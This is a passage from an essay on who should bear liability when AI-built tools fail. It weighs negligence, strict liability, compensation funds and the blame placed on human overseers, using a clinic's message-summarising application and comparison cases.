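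Another difficulty, Selbst argues, is that if responsibility moves to the makers, professionals can shed their own duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". A doctor who stopped reading her patients' messages would then owe them less. This is a strong reason not to excuse the clinic altogether, but it doesn't require excusing the platform, because each can owe a precaution.

Strict duties might also shut out people who gain from building their own tools. Edeokoh writes in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that "citizen builders" at the consultancy Thoughtworks can now make applications they could not have built before. Suppose one application in a hundred carries an expected loss of €1,000 a year and the others almost none. A platform that had to pay for all the harm could add about €10 a year to every account, which might drive away people with small projects. It could also charge by risk, or refuse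 to host medical data. The teacher with the school-trip application would then pay more than a hobbyist, because she stores children's names and birth dates, and the clinic might go back to its inbox. The manager would be worse off, but it is not clear that the patients would be, since they never agreed to bear the risk that made the application cheap.

A duty limited to careful design would cost builders less. But a platform that pays only when it has been careless owes nothing for leaks that occur despite its care, so it has no financial reason to consider how many clinics to sign up. Contracts may not create that incentive either. Tschider argues that clauses limiting liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause.

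Courts may find it too difficult to identify the cheapest avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's objection that technology changes too fast, and social costs are too uncertain, for them to do so. Rizzo prefers strict liability because it would spare courts such calculations. His objection has some force against the figures of €5 and €800, which nobody has measured. It matters less when the gap between such figures is so wide that rough estimates would give the same answer.

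### The person nearest to the failure

Calabresi's test compares the parties in their existing positions. Other writers ask who arranged the work so that a particular person would take the blame.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other official documents from around the world. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". Green cites evidence that people can't reliably provide the review such policies call for, yet the policies allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as someone reviews its decisions. Green argues that they therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to low-level staff. In February 2025 Green was still making the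 point that overseers have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could start using the algorithm only after approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should drop human oversight and let algorithms decide.

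*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Its cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and an Air France crash. MIT Technology Review reports that investigators traced one of these cases to poor system design as well as insufficient pilot training, but that the public blamed only the pilots.

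The same issue arose in 2018, when a semi-autonomous Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. According to VentureBeat, an Arizona grand jury charged the car's backup driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment.

Elish's account explains why blame so often lands on the nearest person, but it doesn't prove that this person is innocent. People are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work, so a driver who misses a hazard after hours of watching has a real excuse, and a better one than a driver who chooses to look away. At the clinic, the receptionist fits Elish's account best, because somebody else chose the application and decided how many summaries she would approve. The manager fits it poorly because she made those decisions, although the platform may have made them look safer than they were.

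Green's remedy, which he wrote for public agencies, also has problems. No electorate could review every application that a small clinic makes in an afternoon. A health authority or doctors' association could instead test one message-sorting application and approve it for many clinics, though this would cause some delay and leave the clinics less free to adapt it. Such a body might also become careless, and its certificate could then reassure people more than a receptionist's click did. Weak oversight may also prevent some harm. A clerk who catches three of eight faulty summaries helps three patients, and removing her because she misses the other five would help nobody. The mistake is to use her presence as the reason for letting the application run.

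### Paying when nobody could have done better

Some errors would occur even if everyone took reasonable care. Selbst warns that people harmed by these errors will regularly go uncompensated, because negligence law doesn't hold anyone liable for them. An AI tool might reduce the number of injuries and still leave the injured worse off than similar victims were before the tool was introduced.

Others have suggested compensating people without first deciding who was at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that courts developed strict liability partly for complicated products whose harms are difficult to foresee. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes a fund for harm from systems that fail the legal test of foreseeability. With a fund, someone harmed wouldn't have to prove whose mistake it was. But a fund would do little to make anyone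 more careful unless each company's contributions depended on its record.

Recent writers disagree about how much the law has to change. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), MacKenzie, a retired American judge, suggests that existing negligence principles may be enough. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes basing liability on the cause of the failure and having developers keep better track of where the parts of their systems come from. Basing liability on cause suits the clinic's two defects because their causes differ, but it may not be possible to trace an omitted symptom to a cause inside a language model.

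### Four verdicts on the same cases

| Argument | Spreadsheet | House | Clinic's omitted symptom | Clinic's open database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose to rely on it | Treasurer | Owner | Clinic | Clinic |
| Nobody owes the impossible | Treasurer, who could have added up the column | Contractor, since the owner couldn't judge the wall | Clinic, which could have tested more or limited the use | Clinic, for going online without an expert |
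| The cheapest avoider pays | Treasurer | Contractor | Clinic, if it knows how often summaries fail | Platform |
| Institutions answer for their arrangements | Club's committee, if nobody reviews the accounts | Contractor's firm and the building authority | Clinic's management, not the receptionist | Clinic's management and the platform |

The spreadsheet case is the least disputed because the treasurer chose the formula, could check it and knew what the total was for. If the program itself added wrongly, its maker would bear the duty instead. If an AI had written the formula, little would change as long as she could still check the total against her own calculation.

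The house example shows what is wrong with the argument from choice. The owner chose to remove the wall, and everyone knows that some walls hold up floors, yet most people would blame the contractor. The owner took reasonable care by hiring someone qualified. He would lose this defence if he had told the contractor to save money by skipping the structural calculation, or if he had knowingly hired someone unqualified.

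The manager who hired an AI resembles an owner who found a cheap handyman through a website that told her to inspect his work. A qualified contractor visits the house, is usually responsible for the work, and in many places needs a permit for it. The coding agent never saw the clinic, and platforms such as Lovable have said that configuring an application is the responsibility of the user who builds it. If the platform had advertised its applications as safe for medical records, the manager would be much closer to an owner who hired a qualified contractor.

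For the open database, responsibility depends on what the platform could detect and what the builder saw. Most of the duty should fall on the platform if it published the application without checking the table, but on the builder if she clicked past the warning "Anyone can read your patients' records." The builder's resources matter too. Axios found an exposed hospital application containing summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and a hospital can be expected to have someone to consult.

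Responsibility for the omitted symptom remains disputed even when everyone is open about the risk. Suppose the developer has disclosed that 1% of summaries leave something out, the screen shows the original message beside each summary, and the doctor has forty patients waiting. The argument from choice places the duty on her because she could have read the message. Green and Elish would place it on whoever gave her forty patients and no time to read. If she owns the clinic and sets her own hours, both views place the duty on her. If she is an employee who has asked for more time and been refused, it would be unfair to blame her for trusting a faulty summary after ninety-nine good ones.
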